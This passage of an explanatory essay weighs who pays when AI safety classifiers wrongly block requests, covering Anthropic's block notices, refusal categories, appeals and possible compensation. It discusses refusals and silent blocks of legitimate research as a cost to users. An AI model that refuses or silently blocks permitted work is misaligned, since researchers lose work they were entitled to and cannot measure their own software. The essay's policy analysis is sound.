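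Anthropic gave other reasons, including a concern in its system card about speeding up developers without comparable safeguards. A spokesperson also cited national security and the American lead in AI chips, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The change made the blocks visible but kept the restriction. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) would have preferred the company to drop this kind of refusal.

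### Would notice, reasons, appeals or compensation change who pays?

Telling users when an action is blocked reduces the burden on them and shifts part of it to the operator, since customers who can see the blocks can complain or leave. One developer replied to the ClaudeDevs post that silent switches had made it impossible to measure how well their own software worked. With a notice, the developer can exclude the affected answers from the measurement.

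Explaining why a request was refused helps the user decide what to do next. According to Anthropic, software that uses Fable 5 through its API now receives the category of the refusal, such as biology or cybersecurity. A researcher can then apply for the right programme or send the task to another model. More detailed reasons would be more useful but would also help attackers see what to change, so a broad category is a reasonable compromise.

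Appeals help only if they are quick and can change the decision. ClaudeDevs invites users to report mistaken blocks with a command, a thumbs-down button or a form, and says the reports help to tune the classifiers. Reporting takes more of the user's time, and most of the benefit goes to later users. Users whose accounts are banned can appeal formally, but Anthropic warns that replies are slower than usual. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) banned about 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals, or about one for every 20 bans. These numbers don't show how many of the users who didn't appeal deserved their bans and how many gave up.

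Compensation would be the most direct way to change who bears the loss. Anthropic could start by no longer charging for blocked biology requests, but attackers could then probe the classifier for free. Paying users for proven false blocks would go further, but someone would have to decide which requests were safe. That is easiest for requests from verified users, who already have the best access. Compensating a biologist would also not help patients who lose a treatment because the research was blocked.

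Compensation for false blocks alone would raise f_b but not f_m, so an operator that already pays too little for misses would block even less. The operator's private cost ratio equals the true ratio only if it bears the same share of both costs. Compensating users for false blocks therefore works best when the operator is also liable to the people whom misses harm.
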